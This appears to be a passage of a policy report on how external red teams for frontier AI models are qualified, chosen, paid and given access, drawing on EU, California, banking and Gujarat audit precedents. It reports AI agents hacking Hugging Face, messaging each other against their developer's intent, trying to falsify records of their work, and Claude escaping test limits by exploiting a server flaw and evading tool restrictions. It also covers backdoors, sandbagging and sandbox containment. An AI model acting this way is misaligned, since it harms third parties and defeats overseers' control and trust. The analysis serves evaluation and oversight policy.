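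The code of practice for general-purpose AI has more specific criteria for external evaluators. Evaluators must have significant knowledge of the risk in question, be skilled and experienced in testing models, have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential business information. Examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams include a PhD, equivalent research experience or three years' work in a relevant field.

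Of the rules compared here, the code comes closest to describing a competent red team. It lists red-teaming as one of several suitable methods, so an external evaluator might use another. Developers that sign the code apply its criteria themselves when they hire evaluators, and they have no official list to choose from. The Commission's AI Office monitors whether they keep their commitments.

| Rule | Who decides that a team is qualified | Must a developer use one? | What it covers |
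|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Risk assessment, which can include red-teaming |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register; the agency can remove them | No | Compliance with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, in practice | Yes, yearly | Compliance |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A federal licensing system | Yes, every six months | Compliance and adequacy of safeguards |
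| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | Yes, if the Commission orders an evaluation | Compliance or systemic risk; can include red-teaming |
| EU code of practice | The developer, using the code's criteria | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Model evaluations, which can include red-teaming |

### The objection that standards and auditors barely exist

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. A common industry objection to such laws is that a state cannot certify people to apply standards nobody has written, and that hardly anyone is qualified to do the work.

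Good evidence supports the first half of this objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. Miranda Bogen, the organisation's chief technologist, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. If a state made audits compulsory too early, auditors might check whatever was easiest, and companies might treat a favourable audit as proof of safety.

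There is also strong evidence that qualified people are scarce. Kennedy and colleagues found that most expert red-teamers work for AI companies, which keep hiring more. Since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

The lack of standards is a much stronger argument against audits than against red-teaming. An auditor needs a standard to compare the company with before signing an opinion, but a red team doesn't need an official standard to show that a chatbot will explain how to make anthrax. An authority does need standards to decide whether a finding should stop a release, but it can start recognising competent red teams before it has settled those standards.

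People also develop standards by testing. In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require some form of outside testing eventually, but thought nobody yet knew what it should look like. In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the company wrote that the way to learn was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". SB 813 gives the state a fairly low-risk way to do this, because a mistake in a voluntary list can be corrected before any release depends on it. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed.

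Companies can hire assessors before standards exist, but without public criteria, each company will decide for itself who is qualified. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluations after this year's cyber incidents. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

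None of these measures increases the number of virologists who can break a chatbot's safeguards. To deal with the shortage, the EU code lets a signatory go without external evaluators if it has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception keeps the shortage from blocking every release, but a developer that wants no outsiders could advertise unattractive terms and report that nobody suitable applied. An official list of qualified teams would make that claim easier to check, because the authority could ask the listed teams whether the developer had contacted them.

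## Who picks and pays the team for a given model

Even a skilled, secure and officially recognised team can test a model too leniently. The risk is greatest when the developer both chooses and pays the team, because a team that reports too many problems may not be hired again.

Suppose a team makes a profit of $500,000 on each test, and a developer plans four more models next year. The team has a 90% chance of being hired to test each one after a mild report, and a 60% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report therefore costs the team $600,000 in expected profit (0.3 × 4 × $500,000), more than it earned from the test. This can affect what the team writes even if nobody offers a bribe. The pressure is unusually strong in AI because so few companies build frontier models, and a team with five possible clients loses a fifth of its market if it offends one of them.

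*Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, records the worry that AI companies could capture the auditors they hire. There is some evidence of this from finance. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so even an honest team may lose its impartiality.

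Government employees avoid the fee, though not political pressure. For private teams there are three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | The developer | The developer, or nobody if the team works for free | The developer picks a friendly team, sets narrow terms or drops a strict team next time |
| Supervised choice | The tested firm, but an authority can object | The tested firm | The team still wants the firm's next contract, and the authority may not know enough to object |
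| Neutral assignment | A body independent of the developer | A central fund | The team may suit the model badly, the body may come under pressure, and there may be too few teams to choose from |

### When the developer chooses

AI developers now freely choose who does most of the outside testing of their models. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied this practice at six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection). They described the developers as gatekeepers who could favour research that suited their own priorities or was less threatening to their business. Some developers brought in outsiders before a release, but mainly to examine risks the company already cared about. The selection process was often too opaque or understaffed to earn much trust.

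The study dates from the spring and summer of 2024 and drew on documents and interviews with researchers, who have their own reasons to want more access. Its evidence that developers could exclude inconvenient testers is clearer than its evidence of how often they did so. Rejected researchers seldom learn whether the reason was the proposal itself, the company's workload or what the testing might find.

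An investigation this summer shows in much more detail what terms a developer can set. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. This was not a test before release, but the outside team depended on the developer in the same way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions with unusual openness.

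METR took no payment, as is its standard policy, but used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the message boards that agents had been using without permission during training since May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

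METR could spend the credits only on OpenAI's models, so unlike a fee, they didn't make anyone at METR richer. But the team could not have done the investigation in the same time without them. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which was more than three people could have read. OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could work, and raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A developer that supplies the computing power for an investigation can slow it down or end it without refusing anything in writing.

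The gift also determined which model METR used to analyse the transcripts. This was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, as The Next Web also pointed out. METR found that the model's analysis often favoured the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to say clearly that an agent had acted maliciously. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out. With money from elsewhere, the team could have paid for a second analysis by another company's model, if OpenAI had let it send the transcripts outside the company.

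METR writes in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgement when they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but it faces much the same conflict as a paid tester, because a team that takes no fee still needs developers to invite it back.

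However, METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI. It reported that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify records of their own work. OpenAI also responded well to criticism of its data. It had planned a single two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, but it then invited the team back twice and supplied around a thousand more. So although there is good evidence that METR was under pressure, there is no evidence that it reached a false conclusion.

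Readers of a company's own account may not see any of these conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls METR and Redwood's work a "third-party assessment", which is accurate but leaves out who chose the dates. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. They also wanted Congress to consider making this compulsory after serious incidents. METR had good reason to accept the terms, because OpenAI didn't have to let anybody in and the alternative was probably no investigation at all. OpenAI's power to refuse access is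 also a good reason for a government not to leave the terms to the developer.

### When a bank chooses and a regulator watches

Financial regulators have used a compromise for more than a decade. Britain has run CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks on important financial firms, since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for many of the European Union's most important financial firms.

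Regulators call this threat-led testing because the testers imitate criminals or hostile states that could plausibly target the firm. They attack the firm's live systems. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, because the staff who defend its systems would be more alert if they knew.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how a test works under DORA:

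1. The authority tells the firm to carry out a test. The firm has three months to send a plan and six months to define the scope.
2. The firm's control team selects the testers and sends the authority evidence of their qualifications. It may not sign a contract if the authority thinks they fall short.
3. A separate provider of threat intelligence proposes attack scenarios, and the firm picks at least three. The authority approves the intelligence report and the testers' plan.
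4. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report to the firm and the authority at least once a week.
5. The testers write up the results within four weeks. The firm later sends the authority a summary, followed by a plan for repairing each weakness.
6. The authority issues an attestation, a document confirming that the firm carried out the test properly.

The requirements for outside testers are more specific than any in California's laws on AI verifiers. The team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. The company must supply five references and have insurance against misconduct and negligence. DORA itself requires testers to be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or to follow a formal code of conduct,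 according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*.

The rules also prohibit some conflicts of interest. For example, testers may not work for a threat-intelligence company helping to defend the firm they are testing. But no rule limits how much of a testing company's income can come from one bank, so a tester with a single large client could meet every requirement and still be afraid of losing that client.

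In exceptional circumstances a firm may hire testers who do not meet all the requirements, as long as it reduces the resulting risks and records how. The Commission expects the firm to show that nobody suitable was available, and the authority can block the contract if it disagrees.

#### The authority and the bank's own staff

DORA allows some firms to use their own employees as testers. According to ISO Docs' *Article 27, Requirements For Testers For The Carrying Out Of TLPT*, the authority must approve this and check that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the firm. An in-house team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past year. This stops a firm from hiring a sympathetic contractor as an employee for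 a single test.

A firm that uses its own staff must bring in outside testers for every third test, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. A mixed team counts as an in-house one, so adding one consultant does not satisfy the rule. The significant banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers for every test.

Those banks normally have a test at least every three years. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the bank buys the red team's services, while a test manager from the authority checks that the test follows the rules. The manager is independent of the bank's control team and is not responsible for the results. If the bank breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, the ECB can end the test and require a new one. In exceptional cases, the ECB can refuse the attestation. The bank may then finish the exercise for its own benefit,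 but the exercise does not count.

The attestation lists the dates, the functions the testers attacked, any they left out, the length of the attack, whether the firm used its own staff, and the documents the authority examined. It does not have to state whether the testers broke in. It should also record any use of the exception for less qualified testers. The form cites this exception as "Article 5(3)", but Article 5 has only two paragraphs, so the drafters probably meant the exception in Article 7.

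In Britain, too, the firm hires the testers, but it has to choose from accredited companies. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* requires firms to give the regulator the results on time and, in most cases, unredacted. The regulator then supervises the repairs. A firm therefore gains less from hiring friendly testers, because it usually cannot remove embarrassing passages before the regulator sees them.

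Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* reports 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST tests, an average of 36 each. The banks paid the testers, who were evidently still willing to report many failures, but the count does not show what they missed. A critic quoted in the same article says the tests are limited and cover only one point in time, and wants more continuous, automated testing alongside them. The *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) calls CBEST "highly effective", but this is the Bank of England's assessment of its own programme.

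#### From banks to AI models

A bank has a strong reason of its own to want a good red team, because it loses money and customers if criminals get in. An AI developer has less to lose from a missed danger. If someone used its model to make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who were not its customers. A finding that delays a launch, however, costs the developer money immediately. Because the developer has less reason than a bank to want a thorough test, an AI authority would need to supervise more closely than a bank regulator to get the same result.

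Under an approval gate, a developer would have a much stronger reason than a bank to look for a lenient team, because a serious finding could keep its model off the market. The ECB describes its tests mainly as a way for a bank to learn, and a bank with 36 weaknesses makes a repair plan and stays open.

Some of the banking rules would not work for AI without changes. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers only since 2022, so a rule requiring five years' experience of attacking modern AI models would exclude almost everyone. Twelve weeks is also a long time for a test when new models appear so often.

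The authority's role would transfer better. Under the EU rules, it needs a test manager and at least one alternate for each test. They must know enough to challenge the testers' proposals but do not have to carry out the attacks. If there were 20 tests a year and each pair of managers handled four, the authority would need ten people. Supervised choice therefore needs only a small staff, and it works even if only two or three outside teams are competent. But it does not remove the payment conflict, because the developer can still reward a mild report with another contract.

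### When somebody else assigns the team

An experiment on polluting factories in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when the inspected company can neither choose nor pay its inspector. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for inaccurate reports. They also could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

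Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200–300, often less than the cost of taking the samples. Some auditors were apparently making up the readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely used them.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

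1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the average cost of a proper audit. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
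4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the old system. This allowed them to compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The results for particles in smoke, an important air pollutant, show how the auditors had been cheating:

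| | Auditors' readings just below the legal limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for these particles, while the repeat readings found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80% but did not eliminate cheating, since a gap remained between 39% and 14%.

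In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at plants where it worked under the new rules than at plants that had hired it directly. This is the most useful result for AI. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so certifying more competent ones would not have solved the problem. An official list of competent AI testers could fail in the same way if developers still choose and pay them.

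The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount, with most of the drop in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. This result is less secure than the one on reporting. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Plants also had a reason to take honest reports seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants in the year before the study. Honest reports about an AI model would have less effect if no authority could act on them.

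The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. With a higher fee but no repeat readings, plants could still pay auditors secretly. Auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency if their readings were repeated but they were not randomly assigned.

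#### A clearinghouse for AI evaluations

In September 2026, Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed a similar system for AI in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. They want a new federal body, unrelated to the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and collect fees from companies that opt in. It would assign auditors to audits, so developers would no longer choose their own. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made expert agencies less independent of politics, so they would have private auditors do the testing and the government oversee them.

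They compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where they think nobody would accept the maker's word alone. They overstate their case when they write that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. Two government bodies, CAISI and AISI, also evaluate models, although both need the developer's consent. The comparison with company accounts also weakens their argument, since public companies generally choose and pay their auditors, subject to official oversight.

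The opt-in fee is the plan's weakest feature because a developer that expected a bad result could stay out of the clearinghouse, whereas the Gujarat plants had to accept their auditors. The companies that joined would then pay for a system that mostly tested careful developers. A law could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to contribute. If 20 models a year each needed two tests at $1 million apiece, the fund would need $40 million, or $8 million from each of five developers. The total is four times CAISI's annual budget, but each share would be a small expense for a frontier developer.

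Political pressure could also return through the choice of team. If presidents now have more control over expert agencies, they may also have more control over a federal clearinghouse. An official could then help a favoured company by sending it the mildest team, without changing any test result. Drawing the team by lot in front of witnesses would make this much harder.

Others have proposed parts of the same idea. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended in 2024 that policymakers set up an independently run programme to give researchers access to models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund under independent management, partly because competitors that pool money can run into antitrust law. Assessors would need a record in red-teaming and good internal security. The plan accepts that money alone is not enough. The Gujarat researchers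 explain that if a fund pays the team but the developer still chooses it, the developer can keep choosing the most lenient team.

### A lottery with three tickets

Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more volunteered than the new system needed. Far fewer teams are capable of red-teaming AI models. Suppose only three can test for a particular danger, and each has a 40% chance of a conflict of interest with a given developer, such as a recent contract or a tester who used to work there. In about 35% of cases, at most one team would be free of conflicts, so random selection would be impossible.

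Even then, the clearinghouse could still hire the only suitable team, pay it a fixed fee and prevent the developer from dismissing it. Much of the benefit in Gujarat probably came from removing this kind of control, which does not require a large pool of teams. The fixed fee would also protect the developer, because a team with no competitors could otherwise demand a very high price for a prompt report. A contract covering several years would give the team a steady income that did not depend on pleasing anyone.

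Central payment would not remove a tester's temptation to please a possible future employer. The accuracy bonus would also be hard to copy, because a second reading at the same chimney should nearly match the first, while two good red teams can honestly find different flaws. A bonus for each finding would encourage teams to report trivial flaws.

Developers have legitimate reasons for wanting a say in who tests their models. An assigned team might also work for a competitor and learn valuable secrets. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers kept their training data private for legal and reputational reasons as well as competitive ones, and a model without safeguards is even more sensitive than training data. A careless team can also cause damage that the developer has to answer for, as happened in Anthropic's misconfigured cyber tests. Under DORA, the bank remains fully responsible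 for the impact of the test on its live systems, which is one argument for letting it choose the testers.

A familiar team also works faster. A new team that spends two days of a ten-day test learning how the developer's systems work loses a fifth of its time. One solution is to use two teams, with the developer choosing one and the clearinghouse the other. The developer's chosen team would bring experience of the model, and the assigned team would make it risky for the first to leave out something obvious. Comparing their lists of problems would also allow a rough estimate of how many both had missed. But every test would use two of the few teams available.

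A cheaper solution is to let developers object to a team, but a small pool makes an unrestricted veto very powerful. With a single veto, a developer can cut its chance of facing a strict team from 33% to zero if one of three teams is strict, but only to 27% if four of 12 are. Until the pool is larger, a developer should have to give specific grounds for objecting, such as a tester's recent job with a competitor or a poor security record, and the clearinghouse should decide whether those grounds are good enough.

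## What the team is allowed to see and do

An independent, well-paid team can still miss a serious problem if the developer gives it no more access than an ordinary customer gets. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They try to explain what "appropriate" access means in practice, since the EU's code of practice calls for it but does not explain it.

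### From the public product to the model's internal values

A team with no special access can only test the product after launch, when criminals can already exploit any gap it finds. It can find the jailbreaks that a customer could find. But when the model fails to answer a dangerous question, the team can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answer. Limits on requests per account may also prevent the team from running enough trials to estimate a failure rate.

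Before release, testers usually get black-box access: they can send the model requests and read its answers but can't look inside it. This can mean testing anything from the finished product to a version like SecureBio's, which has no filters or trained refusals to hide the model's knowledge. Some testers can also read the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing or not trying, although the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

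Black-box testers are likely to miss behaviour that appears only in response to a rare input. The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model to respond to a particular trigger. A five-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10^20 sequences, so no team will find it by guessing.

Grey-box access gives testers a partial view of the model's workings, which might include the probability the model assigns to each possible next word or the scores its safety filters give to a request. Suppose a model usually refuses a request but has a 0.2% chance of starting its reply with the first step of a recipe. A team that could only read answers would have a 55% chance of missing this in 300 attempts, while a team that could see the probabilities might spot it in one. A bad first word doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, so the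 second team would still have to check.

Grey-box testers may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can reveal dangerous abilities hidden by the model's refusals. It is especially useful for models that customers can download or fine-tune themselves, because attackers could do the same. The team would still miss any behaviour that neither questions nor extra training brings out.

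With white-box access, testers can see and change all the values the model computes as it handles a request. They can see how a small change to each value would alter the answer, which lets them calculate an attack instead of guessing one. They can also look for internal patterns associated with lying or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test). This could help with models that recognise tests, because the testers would no longer depend on what the model writes.

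The evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluators had tried it on a closed model by January. A criminal using a chatbot through a website can't see the model's internal values, so an attack that relies on them is better evidence of what would happen if someone stole the model than of everyday misuse.

Information about the model can help a team find other gaps. A biology team that knows which topics the developer removed from the training data can check whether the model learned them anyway. Full transcripts of the developer's own tests can show whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model or a poor test. But outsiders often can't verify what they are told. For one model, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful to know, but less useful than seeing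 the results would have been.

Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three recommended levels:

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: use snapshots and a version without refusals, read the reasoning, switch filters on and off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
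| AL2 | Grey-box: also see word probabilities and filter scores, and fine-tune the model | Also the methods of internal tests and the set-up of the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: also see and change internal values, and test the filters separately | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, with full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

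By this reasoning, an approval gate would often require AL3, which nobody has yet tried on a closed model. AL2 is more realistic. Charnock and colleagues consider it "clearly within reach", since developers have already offered most of its parts separately. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have given filter scores and lists of known weaknesses to AISI and CAISI. The levels are based on public information and one reading of the EU code, so a developer could reasonably dispute what the minimum is. Still, an authority could use them in a contract as a more precise standard than "appropriate".

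### Twenty days on paper

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had one week. METR had ten business days with each of two Claude models this September, half the recommended time. The 30-day maximum in the US order comes to about 21 business days, if a developer offers all of it.

Doubling the length of a test more than doubles the time for attacking the model, because some of the work takes the same time however long the test lasts. If a team needs five days to connect its tools and fix faults, and three days to write its report, a ten-day test leaves two days for attacks and a 20-day test leaves 12. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and may find only the obvious weaknesses.

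Longer tests take up the developer's staff time, can delay a release and leave more time for the model to change before the launch.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since a team that sees the model's word probabilities needs fewer trials. Extra documents help less in a short test because the team doesn't have time to read them. More time can't fully replace deeper access, because a team with only black-box access could spend a year looking for a well-hidden backdoor without finding it.

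### What could leak

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and structure from the word probabilities it returned. A tester who works for several companies might accidentally pass one company's methods to another. A dishonest tester given a model without safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack.

The worst loss would be the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of the developer's controls. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this leak as an example of accidental exposure. The leak is a strong argument against sending testers the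 files, but a weaker one against deep access, because testers can examine many internal values through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The report centres on a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. "High" means that the access is a primary means of carrying out an attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly.

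The matrix rates the risk of model theft as high when a team can read a closed model's internal values, because somebody with that access might copy the weights directly. It rates the risk as medium when the team can only ask the model ordinary questions, because a thief would have to send huge numbers of them and train an imitation on the answers.

The developer can then look up the protections against theft. It could block exports from the testers' workspace and run the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that lets approved programs use the weights without letting anyone copy them. The developer and the testing organisation would together screen the testers, limit access to what the evaluation needs, and log and review every session. Their contract would protect trade secrets and require the team to destroy its data afterwards.

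A simple limit on how much data can leave the workspace can help protect a model's weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, copying them all would take 1,000 days. The same limit would not stop a jailbreak from leaking, because a tester could memorise it. For dangerous findings, it is more useful to vet the testers and agree in advance how they will report and store what they find. This need for secrecy also limits what a team can publish.

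Some of the ratings are odd when applied to a red team. Ordinary question-and-answer access gets a high rating for jailbreaks, although the developer has invited the team to find them. Write access, which lets testers alter the model, has the highest ratings overall, but testers can alter a separate copy that no customer will use.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers took part in the workshops. The matrix leaves out government testers and open models. For an authority, its most important omission is the risk of refusing access. A developer can use a "high" rating to decide which protections to install, but the rating doesn't show whether a theft is likely or whether the danger the team might miss is worse than theft.

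### Working inside the developer

Some gaps are in a company's own systems, so testers can't find them by questioning the model. OpenAI reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of its agents' internal activity, but it did not run its monitors of model reasoning during the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An outside team with only API access could have tested the model for months without learning this.

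*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting independent evaluators work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could inspect internal systems, read documents and interview staff. A developer could instead build a copy of its systems for outsiders to test remotely, but they would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, particularly as the real systems keep changing.

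In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Teams working on site may still lack full access. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face attack or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

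Charnock and colleagues recommend that these assessments start with three subjects:

1. whether the company monitors its AI agents properly;
2. whether it restricts what those agents can reach;
3. whether its models behave as intended throughout their training and use.

Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request. The assessments would be continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents.

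Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement of this kind. Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support. These promises are voluntary, so each company can still decide what "employee-like" means.

#### Locked rooms and cooling-off periods

Evaluators inside a company may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their work. Other industries already deal with this problem:

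- Banks under inspection by the European Central Bank provide a lockable room, and the inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them.
- Visitors to American facilities that hold certain classified intelligence give up their phones and other devices, and staff escort anyone without clearance.
- In American patent cases, the other side's reviewers may have to read source code on a secured computer, with no copies leaving the room and a log of every inspection.
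- Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

Most of these rules would suit an AI company with few changes, and they are why working on site can be safer than sending access credentials over the internet. The waiting period is harder to copy because it would need to cover the developer's competitors as well. AI companies employ most of the experts in the field, so a year's ban might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

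Developers also worry about legal risk. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A court could likewise order the disclosure of an embedded evaluator's notes, which could then be used against the developer. If assessments stay voluntary, only companies that let evaluators in take on this risk, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

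Embedded assessments suit some dangers much better than others. They are valuable for finding out whether a company could lose control of its own agents, and they could cover models that never go on sale. But a virologist testing whether a model helps with pathogens would gain little from attending staff meetings. Few organisations can do this work, so sending people to a developer's offices may leave them with fewer for tests before release. Evaluators who sit beside the same engineers for a year may also start to share their assumptions, so an authority would have to weigh familiarity with the company's systems against a fresh view.

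### When the test causes harm

The access that makes a test informative can also make it dangerous, as the break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured cyber tests showed. One of the four break-ins, which Anthropic dates to January 2026, went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. This was its standard practice for cyber tests at the time, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is.

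Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

1. Run the test in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the sandbox before each evaluation.
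2. Have the model look for a way out of the sandbox first, offline and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
3. Confirm that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for a solution elsewhere.
4. State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and stop any run that goes beyond its limits.

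The fourth rule comes from the incidents, in which the partner's false claim about internet access may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. In one case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website.

These precautions make some results harder to interpret. Real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can help them do. If a model is told to stay in its sandbox and does, the test doesn't show whether it would stay there without the instruction. Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet, if it and the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. An authority could apply the same condition, but it should set the rules itself so that a developer can't use security as an excuse to exclude a strict team.

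Tests outside cybersecurity also need containment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

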